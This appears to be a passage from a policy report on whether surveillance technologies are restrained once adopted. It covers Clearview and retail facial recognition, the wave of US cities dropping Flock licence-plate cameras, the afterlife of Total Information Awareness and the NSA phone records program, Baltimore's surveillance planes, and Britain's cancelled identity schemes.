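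Clearview's product is also becoming more powerful. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes a tool that could match a face and then automatically research the person's background, online identity and associates. The lawsuits largely confined Clearview to one market, but they have not limited what its product can do there.

### Shops and venues

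The FTC took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in December 2023. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff had followed, searched or ejected customers because of false matches. Lane (2026) notes in *Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* that the software repeatedly misidentified Black women. The FTC's order barred the chain from using the technology for security for five years and made it delete the images and any software built from them.

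The order changed little at Rite Aid, which had stopped using the system in 2020 and would close its last shops in 2025. It gave other retailers a reason to test their software and train their staff but did not forbid them to scan customers. The grocery chain Fairway, for example, defends the practice as a way to stop repeat shoplifters who drive up prices for everyone else.

James Dolan, who owns Madison Square Garden, the New York arena, has used facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms are suing his company. At Radio City Music Hall, another of his venues, staff turned away a mother accompanying a Girl Scout troop because she worked at one of those firms. The company argued in an unsigned statement to Lane that people have always recognised one another's faces and now do it electronically, but no doorman could memorise the staff of dozens of law firms.

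Dolan's company also applied its ban on lawyers at the Chicago Theatre, which it runs, but did not use face recognition to enforce it there because of the Illinois Act. The owner, the policy and the available software were the same in both cities, which makes this one of the clearest comparisons in the record of surveillance restraints.

New York City has a weaker rule. Since 2021, businesses that collect customers' biometric data have had to post a sign, and they may not sell the data, but customers who object to the collection can only shop elsewhere. Guerrero (2026) reports in *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition* that such signs appeared at a Wegmans supermarket in Manhattan in January 2026.

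Council member Shahana Hanif's bill would replace the notice requirement with a ban on stores, arenas and other businesses open to the public using faces, voices, fingerprints or gait to identify customers. Customers could sue for up to $5,000 for each intentional or reckless breach. Sponsors first introduced the bill in 2023. By mid-August 2026, 28 of the 51 council members sponsored it and Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration supported it. Lane reported that it still needed the backing of the council's speaker, Julie Menin.

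The bill had not passed by mid-November. On 12 November the council instead approved Menin's own proposal to ban surveillance pricing, in which a company uses personal data to set the price each shopper sees (Kim, 2026, *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*). The next day the campaign group S.T.O.P. welcomed the vote and renewed its call for a ban on face scanning. For now, shops and arenas in New York can still scan people's faces if they put up a sign.

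### The four questions applied to companies

The products worked well enough to attract users, and businesses wanted them. Demand was strongest for Clearview and the shops' systems, whose customers wanted to solve crimes or prevent losses. Facebook's tagging is a weaker example because the company could drop it without losing much.

Private lawsuits were the main restraint on companies where the law allowed them, and in Texas the main restraint was enforcement by the state. The European fines, though nominally larger than the penalties in most Illinois cases, had little visible effect on Clearview. The difference seems to be whether a court can enforce a penalty against the company. Illinois can do so against a business with property or customers in the United States, while a Dutch regulator has little to seize from one that has neither in Europe. The threat of a lawsuit has also restrained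 some firms, such as Sony, without anyone suing them.

The Illinois Act has lasted 18 years, during which face recognition went from unreliable to routine. The Act also survived an amendment that businesses had lobbied for. Facebook has kept automatic tagging off for five years, but Meta was matching faces again, for other purposes, within three. Clearview has stayed out of most private sales since 2022.

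Other suppliers have replaced much of what the two companies gave up. Apple and Google still sort people's own photo collections by face. PimEyes, a website that searches the internet for faces, sells the public a service much like the one Clearview can no longer offer private buyers. In 2024 two Harvard students identified strangers by connecting a pair of Meta's glasses to PimEyes, so anyone willing to assemble such a system can already do what Meta hesitates to offer. Few people have done so, and a built-in feature on millions of pairs of glasses would affect far more passers-by.

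## Why did US cities turn against license plate cameras, and what followed?

Cities turned against license plate cameras after residents learned how widely police shared the records and how some officers had misused them. Most of the anger was directed at one company, Flock Safety of Atlanta. By the end of August 2026, more than 200 cities and counties had dropped it, equal to about 3 per cent of the police agencies it served. Some bought similar cameras from a competitor, while others, including San Diego, have so far gone without.

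### How Flock's network works

Flock leases out solar-powered cameras mounted on roadside poles. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, each camera photographs every passing vehicle to capture its plate, make, colour and unusual features. If police are already looking for the car, the system alerts nearby officers. It also keeps records of all the other cars, usually for 30 days, so police can look up where a car went before anyone suspected its driver.

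Officers can search camera records without a plate number. Gioino (2026), in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*, describes the hunt for the gunman who killed two people and wounded eight at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, on 13 December 2025. Investigators had little more than a tip about a grey Nissan with Florida plates. They searched the records of more than 70 cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since 1 December. From these sightings they learned its plate number and that it was a rental. In less than a week, police traced the man to a storage unit in New Hampshire.

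A police department can also open its records to other departments and search theirs. One camera shows only when a car was at a particular junction. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Gioino that a search across thousands of towns can show where the driver sleeps, works and worships.

Flock was founded in 2017 and sold first to homeowners' associations, but police contracts later came to dominate. By August 2026 it had more than 120,000 cameras, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). The cameras were in over 5,000 communities across 49 states, and about 7,000 of the country's more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies were customers. The company has reported more than 20 billion vehicle scans a month, a figure The Washington Times repeats from Wikipedia. That is roughly 60 a month for every person in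 the United States.

### Do the cameras solve crimes?

Flock told Axios that it had aided about a million police investigations in 2025 and helped find about 10,000 missing people. San Diego's police credited their plate readers with helping in about 600 investigations and more than 400 arrests, helping solve four homicides, and recovering about $6 million in stolen property, according to *San Diego Council Keeps License-Plate Reader Network Under Tighter Rules*, an automated news summary from Particle.news.

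These figures come from the seller and a user, and they count cases in which the cameras played some part. They don't show how many of those cases detectives would have solved anyway. To find that out, a researcher would have to compare similar towns with and without cameras, or the same towns before and after. Such a study should be easier now because so many places switched their cameras off in 2026.

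The Brown case is more persuasive than the totals because it shows what the cameras contributed. Police had a description that fitted many cars, and the search gave them a plate number. Austin's mayor, Kirk Watson, made a similar argument in May 2026, when he said the technology could have helped police find three suspects in a citywide shooting spree more quickly. Austin had ended its Flock contract in June 2025.

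The cameras also make mistakes. An inspector general's audit in Los Angeles alleged that in two months the police investigated 161 car owners because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen (Smalley, 2026, *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*).

### What people learned about the searches

In May 2025 a sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock's license plate camera records nationwide for a woman suspected of having had an abortion. The search included records from towns whose residents had no say in Texas law and had probably expected the cameras to be used to catch car thieves.

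Some police forces did not know who could search their own data. According to an oversight board's paper for the City of Berkeley (2026), police in Mountain View, California, discovered early that year that Flock had turned on a "nationwide" setting without telling them. The setting let federal agencies, including the Air Force, search the city's records in violation of state law. Flock had also enabled statewide search on 29 of the city's 30 cameras. Mountain View had a policy against this kind of sharing.

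These discoveries mattered more because of the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) cites a July ACLU count of more than 55 localities that had ended contracts within a year over concerns that federal immigration officials could access the data.

Reports of misuse by individual officers reached people who had no objection to the crackdown. In August 2026, police in Florida arrested an officer over more than 700 searches for his estranged wife's car in under two years. The Washington Post found nearly 50 officers charged with or accused of misusing the cameras, many to follow current or former partners. The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, lists more than 150 problem cases, though some are errors in reading plates rather than misuse.

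The 150 cases are very few compared with a million investigations a year, but the institute thinks it has missed many because officers rarely have to give a specific reason for a search. Police chiefs also won't find misuse if they never check the search logs.

The opposition came from both parties. Lago Vista, a Texas community that Donald Trump won by 20 points in 2024, voted unanimously in August to end its contract. By that month, people had also vandalised Flock cameras in at least 36 states.

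### How many places dropped Flock

The cancellations began slowly, then sped up. The San Francisco Standard, whose figures Gioino reports, found 82 terminated contracts in 28 states between August 2021 and May 2026, 39 of them in the last five months. Denver left its contract in February 2026, and Boston, Flagstaff and Santa Clara suspended or ended theirs in March.

Cities then began dropping Flock much faster. Secure Justice, a privacy group in Oakland, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026).

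News reports usually call all of these decisions terminations, but Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* also includes suspensions and decisions not to renew. It covers sheriffs and other institutions as well as cities and counties. Volunteers help maintain the list, and its dates are approximate because they reflect a vote or an announcement, not the day the cameras were turned off. A suspension may be brief. In October, Lincoln Park, Michigan, covered its cameras with black plastic bags while the council considered what to do (photograph in Primack, 2026, *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff*).

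The 214 departures come to 3 per cent of about 7,000 police customers, or about 4 per cent of 5,000 communities. Neither percentage is exact, because the tracker counts different kinds of organisations, but on any reasonable count the great majority of customers stayed. A full year at August's pace, however, would remove about 1,080 customers, equal to 15 per cent of the police agencies.

Far more cities have dropped license plate cameras than the twenty or so that have banned police facial recognition. But cancelling a contract is weaker than a ban, because a later council can sign a new contract.

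### How Flock responded

Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, told Gioino in August that the company was gaining customers ten times as fast as it was losing them. He said local communities, not Flock, decided how long to keep data and whom to share it with.

That month Flock also announced new safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Its software would lock out an officer whose searches looked abnormal until someone reviewed them. Officers would have to enter a case code before each search, and each city could limit outside agencies' searches of its data to kinds of crime it chose. Flock cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, with an exception for evidence in a particular case.

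The shorter period can leave detectives with less evidence. A seven-day limit would probably have erased some of the 14 sightings in the Brown case, though one clear photograph might have been enough. Langley wrote that when police search without a full plate number, they do so within a week over 90 per cent of the time. Bowman objected that seven days is only a recommendation, so the limit still depends on each city's contract. DeFlock, a group that campaigns against the cameras, rejected the whole package and said the cameras were "coming down".

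Langley, Flock's chief executive, admitted in October that the company had never dropped a police customer over abuse, though he said it would if one knowingly broke the law (Constantin (2026), *If a customer knowingly broke the law, we would fire them*). In another remark, quoted in the title of TechRadar's *‘We shouldn’t pause progress’*, he argued that cities should keep the cameras. He would have little need to argue this if he thought their spread was inevitable.

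On 2 December Flock announced that it was laying off 28 per cent of its staff. Newsday's *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) puts the cut at nearly 400 jobs and links it to slower growth than the company had expected. *Flock lays off over quarter of staff after nationwide backlash* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that investors had valued the company at $8.4 billion eight months earlier, and that the founders called the past year their "most challenging". The founders attributed some of the company's troubles to the industry as a whole, so the backlash may not explain all of the cuts.

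### Florida, Texas and Los Angeles

Two Republican governors acted within days of each other. On 28 August Greg Abbott barred Texas state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, just before the Texas Tribune reported that one agency had quietly put $30 million from a tax on car insurance into them. Cities can still pay for cameras themselves under the order, but El Paso and several smaller places soon ended their contracts. Abbott's office pointed to a police officer in Lufkin whom prosecutors had charged with 100 felonies over misuse of Flock data.

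Florida's transport department went further on 31 August and barred every company's plate readers from state highways. Governor Ron DeSantis had said a few days earlier that a drive to a petrol station was "none of the government's damn business". The rule doesn't cover city streets, but several sheriffs dropped Flock after DeSantis spoke, and many of them stopped using its cameras everywhere.

The Los Angeles police objected to their contract with Flock more than to the cameras. They announced in July that they would not renew it because of a dispute over who owned the data. One agreement let the company keep data for five years and use it for "any purpose in Flock's sole discretion". The department drafted new terms to stop any supplier from training AI on the city's data, and it was still negotiating with Flock in early September. The police commission also voted to require public input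 and its own approval for any new plate reader contract.

### San Diego switched off two camera networks in six years

About ten years ago San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and other sensors. The city's sustainability department had proposed them as a way to inform residents about traffic and parking. The police took well over a year to realise that the 3,000 lights contained cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, a local refugee and immigrant group. In 2018 the police began using the footage to investigate crimes, including a deadly shooting at a restaurant.

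Residents then asked who could watch the footage. Civil rights groups, immigrant groups and technology experts formed a coalition called TRUST SD, and by late summer 2020 the whole network was off.

The coalition's campaign also led to an oversight law that has applied to the city's surveillance tools since 2022. The police need the council's approval before they deploy such a tool, and the council reviews its approvals every year. A privacy advisory board gives the council its opinion, which the council can ignore.

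The cameras came back under this law. In August 2023 the council approved video cameras and plate readers on 500 streetlights (Axios, *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras*, 2023). There were far fewer cameras than before, but Flock's software made them more powerful because police could now search for a particular car.

The law did not always restrain the police. EFF reported that they used the equipment at Comic-Con and Pride without the required approval. In November 2025, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board told the council in its *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) that neither Flock nor the police were complying with the law. It recommended that the city stop using plate readers until they had made changes. The next month the council voted 5–3 to keep them, despite the disclosure of a data breach that had lasted from late December 2023 to mid-January 2024, as Tamrat reported.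 That December the police also signed up for another Flock product, Nova, without a public review, saying it was exempt, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Opponents tried again to cancel the $2 million-a-year contract during the budget debate in June 2026, but only four of the nine council members backed them, one fewer than they needed (Voice of San Diego). Stephen Whitburn, who had repeatedly voted for the cameras, joined the four on 13 October, saying many residents feared that immigration agents were using the cameras. Eight days later, a council committee voted to end the contract. Mayor Todd Gloria, who could veto the decision, said that month that limiting plate readers meant "making life easier for criminals".

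On 12 November news broke that the police had used the readers to track one of their officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. The department said it had used plate readers in six internal investigations and that its policy allowed this. Council member Raul Campillo called it inappropriate surveillance and withdrew his support. His switch gave opponents six votes, enough to override a veto, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost from the broadcaster KPBS. Gloria announced the next day that he would not use his veto.

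The San Diego council voted 7–0 on 16 November, with two members absent, to withdraw permission for the plate readers. It also voted 5–2 to withdraw permission for the streetlight cameras, but kept dozens of other police surveillance tools (PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026)). By noon the next day, only two administrators had access to the plate reader system. The city asked Flock to erase all data that police had not saved as evidence. Workers were due to start taking the cameras down on 7 December, according to FlockAware's *San Diego begins removing Flock cameras* (2026), a news page from the maker of an app that maps the cameras.

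The scandal probably affected the margin more than the result. Whitburn had given opponents a majority a month earlier, though without Campillo a veto might have defeated them. The annual review also mattered, because supporters had to defend the cameras in public every year. California's moratorium on face matching with body cameras instead put the burden on opponents of the technology, because it would expire unless renewed.

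News reports from the weeks after the vote mention no replacement. The council withdrew permission for plate readers in general, so the police would need its approval again before using another company's. Other agencies in the county still run their own plate readers.

### Which places changed supplier and which went without

Denver's police still have plate readers. The city replaced Flock with Axon, a rival supplier, and added rules on how long to keep data and how to share it with federal authorities. Fresno's council voted 7–0 on 3 December for a five-year agreement with Axon that includes plate readers, but it will not let the new cameras go online until someone has presented a privacy policy. Both cities are changing suppliers but keeping plate readers, under tighter conditions than before.

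Other places seem to have given up fixed readers. Columbus, Ohio, will stop using them when its Flock contract expires on 25 December, according to *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (Focal News, 2026). Alexandria, Virginia, cancelled its Flock contract in October and planned to write rules for any future surveillance technology. The vice mayor said this was not a change of vendor (*Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday*, Belmore, 2026). Such rules could still be a step towards hiring a new supplier later.

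San Jose kept its 500 or so Flock cameras but cut storage from a year to 30 days, as KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* reports. The council also told city staff to look at other suppliers. Peter Ortiz, the council member who pushed for this, told San José Spotlight that he objected to Flock, not to plate readers. A change of company will satisfy anyone who shares his view, so campaigns aimed at one brand may achieve less than they appear to.

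West Hollywood renewed its contract unchanged despite angry public meetings. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department polices the city, and a lawyer who spoke to Gioino thought council members might have hesitated to remove a tool the sheriff had come to rely on. This is a small example of the momentum Hughes described in large systems.

Cancellations can also lead to more cancellations. When police in Round Rock, Texas, stopped using Flock in December, their chief cited an expiring grant, pending state legislation and a fall in the number of agencies taking part. A shared database becomes less useful to each member when others leave, so one city's cancellation slightly weakens the case for renewal in nearby cities. Leasing also makes it easier to cancel, because a city that leases its cameras has no expensive equipment to write off. Even in San Diego, where Flock says it does not own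 the cameras, the company that supplied the hardware agreed to remove it at no cost.

### The four questions applied to license plate cameras

Police clearly wanted the cameras, and Flock was taking in more than $500 million a year by the first half of 2026. Nobody has established how many additional crimes the cameras help solve, but demand was strong enough that giving them up counts as a real case of restraint.

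Elected officials imposed most of the restraints, by voting on contracts and issuing orders about roads and money. Courts have done little so far, though the ACLU's local foundation sued San Diego in September. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court required a warrant when police obtain someone's precise location history, and Bowman argues that the ruling could eventually limit plate reader networks. Round Rock cancelled partly because of cost, as its grant was running out, so its cancellation is weaker evidence of restraint than San Diego's.

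Most of these decisions are only months old, and they may not last. San Diego's first shutdown lasted less than three years before the council approved a more capable system. Austin's decision has held for about 18 months, even though its mayor publicly regretted the loss of the cameras after a shooting spree. The cancellations show that cities can remove a network that police already use every day, although San Diego had approved its plate readers only three years earlier, so they had little time to become entrenched.

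Displacement is common but far from universal. Denver and Fresno moved to Axon, and a city's vote does not cover cameras run by businesses, homeowners' associations or neighbouring police forces. Flock itself is moving into other tools. In August, more than half of its new revenue already came from products other than plate readers, and Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team*, its statement on the layoffs, lists drones first among the areas it will concentrate on.

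## What became of government surveillance programs after they were stopped?

Anyone in San Diego can see whether the cameras are gone, but it is much harder for outsiders to tell whether an intelligence agency has ended a secret program. Congress defunded Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon data-mining program, in 2003, but parts of it continued under other names. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, had to end its bulk collection of phone records in 2015 and later gave up the narrower program that replaced it. Baltimore's surveillance planes stopped flying in 2020. Britain has cancelled two national identity schemes, although other services now do part of the same job.

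### Total Information Awareness moved to other agencies

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set out to find terrorists through the ordinary records they leave when they plan an attack, such as room rentals and ticket purchases. Researchers under John Poindexter, a retired admiral, wanted software that could search many government and commercial databases at once and pick out combinations of purchases and journeys that resembled a plot.

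Nobody has shown publicly that such patterns are distinctive enough to be useful. The United States had about 290 million people in 2003, so even a system that wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 would have flagged about 29,000 innocent people.

DARPA gave the program an alarming name, Total Information Awareness, and its office an even more alarming logo, which showed an eye on top of a pyramid gazing at the globe. John Poindexter, who ran the office, was also unlikely to reassure the public, since a jury had convicted him of lying to Congress in the Iran-Contra affair, though an appeals court overturned the verdict. In September 2003, Congress ended the program's funding and closed the office.

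Reporters found out in 2006 that much of the work on Total Information Awareness (TIA) had survived. National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) reported, from documents and intelligence sources, that the research had moved to a group that builds technology mainly for the NSA. According to PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games*, one surviving contract paid the company Hicks & Associates $19 million to build a prototype, which was renamed "Basketball". Another paid SAIC $3.7 million for tools to help analysts anticipate attacks. Schneier (2006), in *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness*, describes Basketball as the core architecture that would have joined all the program's tools together, and says the SAIC project was renamed "Topsail". Newsweek's sources, quoted in *TIA Reboots* (2006), thought Topsail was the core instead.

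That February, Senator Ron Wyden asked three intelligence chiefs at a public hearing whether Poindexter's projects had moved to their agencies, according to Democracy Now!'s *Total Information Awareness Lives On Inside*. Two said they did not know. The third, Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA until the year before, offered to answer in a closed session.

National Journal wrote that Congress had stopped the program "in name only", but Congress had allowed some of the work to continue. The 2003 law made an exception for counterterrorism tools described in a classified annex, if agencies used them abroad or only against people who were not American citizens. The evidence from 2006 shows that agencies kept paying for prototypes, but not that anyone ran the complete system on Americans' shopping and travel records, though outsiders have no good way to rule that out.

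The ban clearly displaced the work and may have made it harder to watch. DARPA had described its plans on a public website, whereas the later contracts stayed secret until someone leaked documents. Congress did prevent an openly acknowledged system for searching Americans' records, but a determinist could fairly reply that the tools kept developing with hardly a break.

### The NSA lost its bulk phone records, then gave up their replacement

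The NSA wanted to find people in the United States who were in touch with known terrorism suspects. Under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a law Congress passed soon after the 2001 attacks, a secret court ordered some phone companies to send the NSA all their customers' call records every day. *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014) notes that the court renewed its order about every ninety days. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept them for five years.

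An analyst started with a "seed", a phone number suspected of a link to terrorism, and looked up every number it had been in contact with. The analyst could then look up those numbers' contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number has 75 new contacts, the first step reaches 75 people, the second 5,625 and the third about 422,000. The NSA used roughly 300 seeds in 2012, so analysts could reach a large part of the population from a small number of suspects.

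Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed the agency's bulk collection of phone records in June 2013. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found that the program had no valid legal basis, according to Hunton's *PCLOB Report Concludes NSA’s Bulk Collection of Customer Phone Records Unlawful*. The board also examined the cases that officials had cited as successes and found none in which the program had directly helped to uncover an unknown terrorist plot, according to a passage reproduced by Free Government Information. The closest was the case of a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might well have found him without the program.

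Two of the board's five members dissented from its recommendation to end the collection. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued against judging such a program only by whether it had already stopped an attack. That is a reasonable point about rare disasters, since a safeguard can be worth having even if it has never been needed. But the program had been running for years, and the board had seen classified evidence of what it produced.

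In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records. The law covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and the judges held that this did not extend to everyone's calls. The court let the collection continue while Congress debated it. In June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk program that November.

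Under the new system, phone companies kept the records. The NSA needed a judge's approval for each seed and could collect records up to two steps from it instead of three. Despite these narrower rules, in 2018 the NSA received more than 434 million call records, including many duplicates, from a program with 11 targets. That year it announced it was deleting everything it had collected under the new system since 2015, because companies had sent records it had no right to receive.

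The NSA stopped using the replacement by early 2019. The oversight board later reported that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information the bureau did not already have. Only one of those two cases led to an investigation. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on renewing it.

#### Did the law end it, or was it worth little?

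Disclosure and legislation ended the bulk program in 2015. Intelligence officials had defended it in public, and there is no sign that they would have given it up that year otherwise. But the Associated Press reported in 2015 that some NSA managers had proposed dropping the program before Snowden's disclosures because they thought it cost too much for what it produced. The replacement ended mainly because it was expensive and troublesome and produced very little. The director of national intelligence gave those reasons when he told Congress in August 2019 that the NSA had suspended it, but he still asked Congress to make the legal power permanent.

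The history of the phone records program is therefore weak evidence that a government will give up a surveillance tool it finds valuable. It is better evidence that agencies can keep a tool of little value for years if nobody outside can check it. After the 2015 debate, the program was subject to reporting rules and outside review, which made its poor results much harder to ignore.

The government also gave up less by ending the phone program because it had other ways to collect information. Section 702, part of a 2008 law, lets the NSA obtain the contents of foreigners' messages from American companies, including messages they exchange with Americans. The NSA also collects communications overseas under presidential authority, without a court order. It had ended a similar bulk program for Americans' email records in 2011, when it could get much of the same information through these other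 routes, according to an internal report obtained by the New York Times. In a letter that Wyden released in January 2024, the NSA acknowledged buying some records of Americans' internet traffic from commercial sellers. None of these sources exactly duplicates the phone database, but because of them, Americans could infer little from the end of one program about how much the government could still learn about them.

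### Baltimore's planes recorded most of the city by day

Baltimore police first tried aerial surveillance in 2016 without telling the public. An Ohio contractor, Persistent Surveillance Systems, flew planes with high-powered cameras over the city for months until news reports revealed the flights, and the police ended them after an outcry. In December 2019 the police commissioner, Michael Harrison, announced a second attempt, though two months earlier he had said he was sceptical of the idea. This time the police held a public meeting and streamed presentations, and a private foundation offered to pay the $3.7 million cost.

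In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the Fourth Circuit Court of Appeals described how the system worked. The cameras took one image every second, each covering about 32 square miles. The planes could cover around 90 per cent of the city for an estimated 12 hours a day, in daylight and good weather. The cameras were capable of higher resolution, but the contract limited it to one pixel per person or vehicle, so a person appeared only as a dot.

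An analyst who knew the place and time of a shooting could still follow the dots that left the scene, either forwards to where they stopped or backwards to where they had come from. Street cameras and license plate readers along the route could then supply a face or a plate number. The contractor aimed to give detectives a first briefing within 18 hours and was supposed to work only on murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings.

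The planes flew over Baltimore from May to October 2020. By early 2021 their images had contributed to about 200 cases, roughly 150 of which were still open. The city had asked the research organisation RAND to evaluate whether the flights improved policing, and the city decided not to continue them after what the court called "mixed results". Baltimore had also elected a new mayor, who opposed the program and took office in December 2020. Disappointing evidence and politics both contributed to the decision, and it is hard to separate their effects.

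A civil liberties audit by the Policing Project at New York University found that the restraints in the contract had not worked as promised. The police had told the city and the courts that the contractor would keep unused images for only 45 days. The contractor kept everything for the first three months. After that, it kept a whole day's images whenever police asked for help with a case from that day, so it kept the images from most days. The audit also found that analysts had watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked one vehicle through 11 stops over three days. In January 2021 the police and the contractor deleted about 86 per cent of the images and kept the rest for prosecutions and defence lawyers.

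#### Why the court treated the planes differently from ordinary cameras

Local activists had sued before the first flight of 2020. They lost in the trial court, and lost again that November before a panel of appeals judges. *En Banc Court Shoots Down Aerial Surveillance Program* (2021) summarises the panel's reasoning that the planes followed anonymous dots for short periods, and that people have no right to expect privacy on a short trip in public. Earlier rulings had allowed police to photograph places from the air and to mount cameras on poles without a warrant.

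In June 2021, the full Fourth Circuit voted 8–7 to reverse the panel's decision on Baltimore's surveillance planes. The planes recorded nearly everyone's movements across the city and stored them, so police could pick a suspect afterwards and look up where that person had been weeks earlier. An officer standing near a pole camera could see the same people it records, but no police force could have tailed a whole population. The majority relied on a 2018 Supreme Court decision that police generally need a warrant to get the location history of someone's phone.

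They also rejected the idea that dots were anonymous. Most people leave home in the morning and return later, so a dot that keeps coming back to one house probably belongs to someone who lives there. The activists had submitted a study of 1.5 million phone users in which four randomly chosen points from each person's location history were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Gaps at night did little to protect anonymity, because police could resume tracking someone from the same house the next day.

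The ruling came months after the flights had ended, but it made restarting them harder. When the judges asked whether the flights could start again, the city's lawyer answered, "Not under this Mayor", and the judges pointed out that officials change their minds. Harrison had changed his within two months. The decision is now an obstacle to such programs in Maryland and four nearby states, because the planes have to record everyone before police have grounds for a warrant against anyone.

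Baltimore's surveillance planes returned within four years of the 2016 shutdown because only public anger had stopped them. A court ruling supports the 2020 shutdown, but it was decided by one vote and did not restrict the city's street cameras or license plate readers. If judges extended its reasoning to plate reader networks such as Flock's, the case would matter far more than the planes did.

### Britain has cancelled identity schemes twice

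British governments issued compulsory identity cards in both world wars and abolished them afterwards. The Institute for Government's *Digital ID cards* explains that the wartime cards lasted until 1952, when critics objected that police and others were using them for purposes unrelated to the war. Tony Blair's government revived the idea in 2002 as a voluntary "entitlement card", then expanded it into a plan to fight illegal working, terrorism and fraud.

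The Identity Cards Act of 2006 created identity cards and a National Identity Register. According to *Summary and Background*, the official notes to the Act, ministers could authorise bodies such as the police to receive a person's entry without that person's consent. Ministers could also make some public services conditional on a card or a check against the register. The register was more intrusive than the card because it would have given many parts of the state a common record of each person, including fingerprints.

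In November 2009, people in Greater Manchester became the first residents able to buy an identity card, for £30. About 15,000 people had one by May 2010. BBC's *Timeline* reports that from 2011 the government planned to register everyone over 16 who applied for a passport, which would soon have added millions of people.

Before the election, the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had both promised to scrap the identity card scheme, and they made repeal their first bill after forming a coalition. LSE's *Scrapping costly, controversial proposals for identity cards* credits the university's own research with shaping both manifestos. That is plausible, but few people had bought the cards, so they were an easy target anyway. The repeal became law in December 2010. According to the Home Office's *ID card database destroyed*, contractors wiped and shredded about 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes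 and certified the destruction.

The Home Office had already spent £292 million on the cards and related work, but ending the suppliers' contracts and destroying the data cost only about £2.6 million, according to *Cancellation of the ID card scheme* (Green, 2011). The coalition stopped the scheme before many people or services depended on it, as Collingridge would have advised. If it had waited five years, hospitals and employers might have built their own systems around the register.

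The repeal protected citizens more than foreigners. The government kept biometric cards for many migrants as residence permits and has since replaced them with an online immigration status. A migrant can generate a temporary code that lets an employer check the migrant's right to work.

#### The digital identity plan of 2025

In September 2025 Keir Starmer's government announced a digital identity that people would keep on their phones. The original design would have required everyone to have one by 2029 to prove their right to work, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Almost three million people signed a petition against it. In January 2026 ministers dropped that requirement, and by March they were presenting the scheme as an easier way to use public services.

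Andy Burnham cancelled the UK's digital ID scheme in July 2026, just before he replaced Starmer as prime minister. Burnham had helped introduce the earlier cards as a junior minister, and had warned in 2025 that the new plan could take up a lot of time and produce nothing. A spokesperson said the money would go to needs such as the cost of living, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). The official budget forecaster had put the cost at £1.8 billion over three years, according to PoliticsHome's *Confusion in Whitehall over Burnham plan to scrap digital ID*. Dunlop and Rutter, in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, reply that nobody had set aside a budget for the scheme, so there were no savings to redirect. They blame its failure on secretive, rushed policymaking, in which the government never explained why employers who ignored paper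 checks would carry out digital ones.

#### Do fifteen years' delay and a different design count as restraint?

Successive British governments had reasons to introduce a national digital identity system, and other countries showed that the technology could work. The National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026) describes how residents of Estonia and Singapore use state-backed digital identities for both public and private services. Britain is rich and has access to the same tools, but it has gone without such a system. This is good evidence against the strict claim that a technology spreads to every country able to use it.

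The 2025 plan also differed importantly from the 2006 scheme because it would have left personal data with separate government departments and created no new central register of fingerprints. If Starmer's version had gone ahead, it would have supported soft determinism fairly well, because the function would have returned after a long delay in a less centralised form. Its cancellation moves the case somewhat towards constructivism, although cost and poor planning clearly contributed.

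Other services now perform some of the stopped programme's functions. GOV.UK One Login lets people prove who they are once and then use several government services. Biometric Update's *UK gov't proceeding with GOV.UK and private sector digital ID plans* reports that Burnham's decision did not stop the government from developing a digital wallet and a driving licence for phones. The National Audit Office counts 275 private firms in the identity business. These services can confirm people's identities without creating a single file on each person.

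A shared login does not connect departments' records, partly because departments use different identifiers and their old systems describe the same person in different ways. These mismatches protect privacy by accident, and a government could gradually remove them without asking Parliament to approve an identity card.

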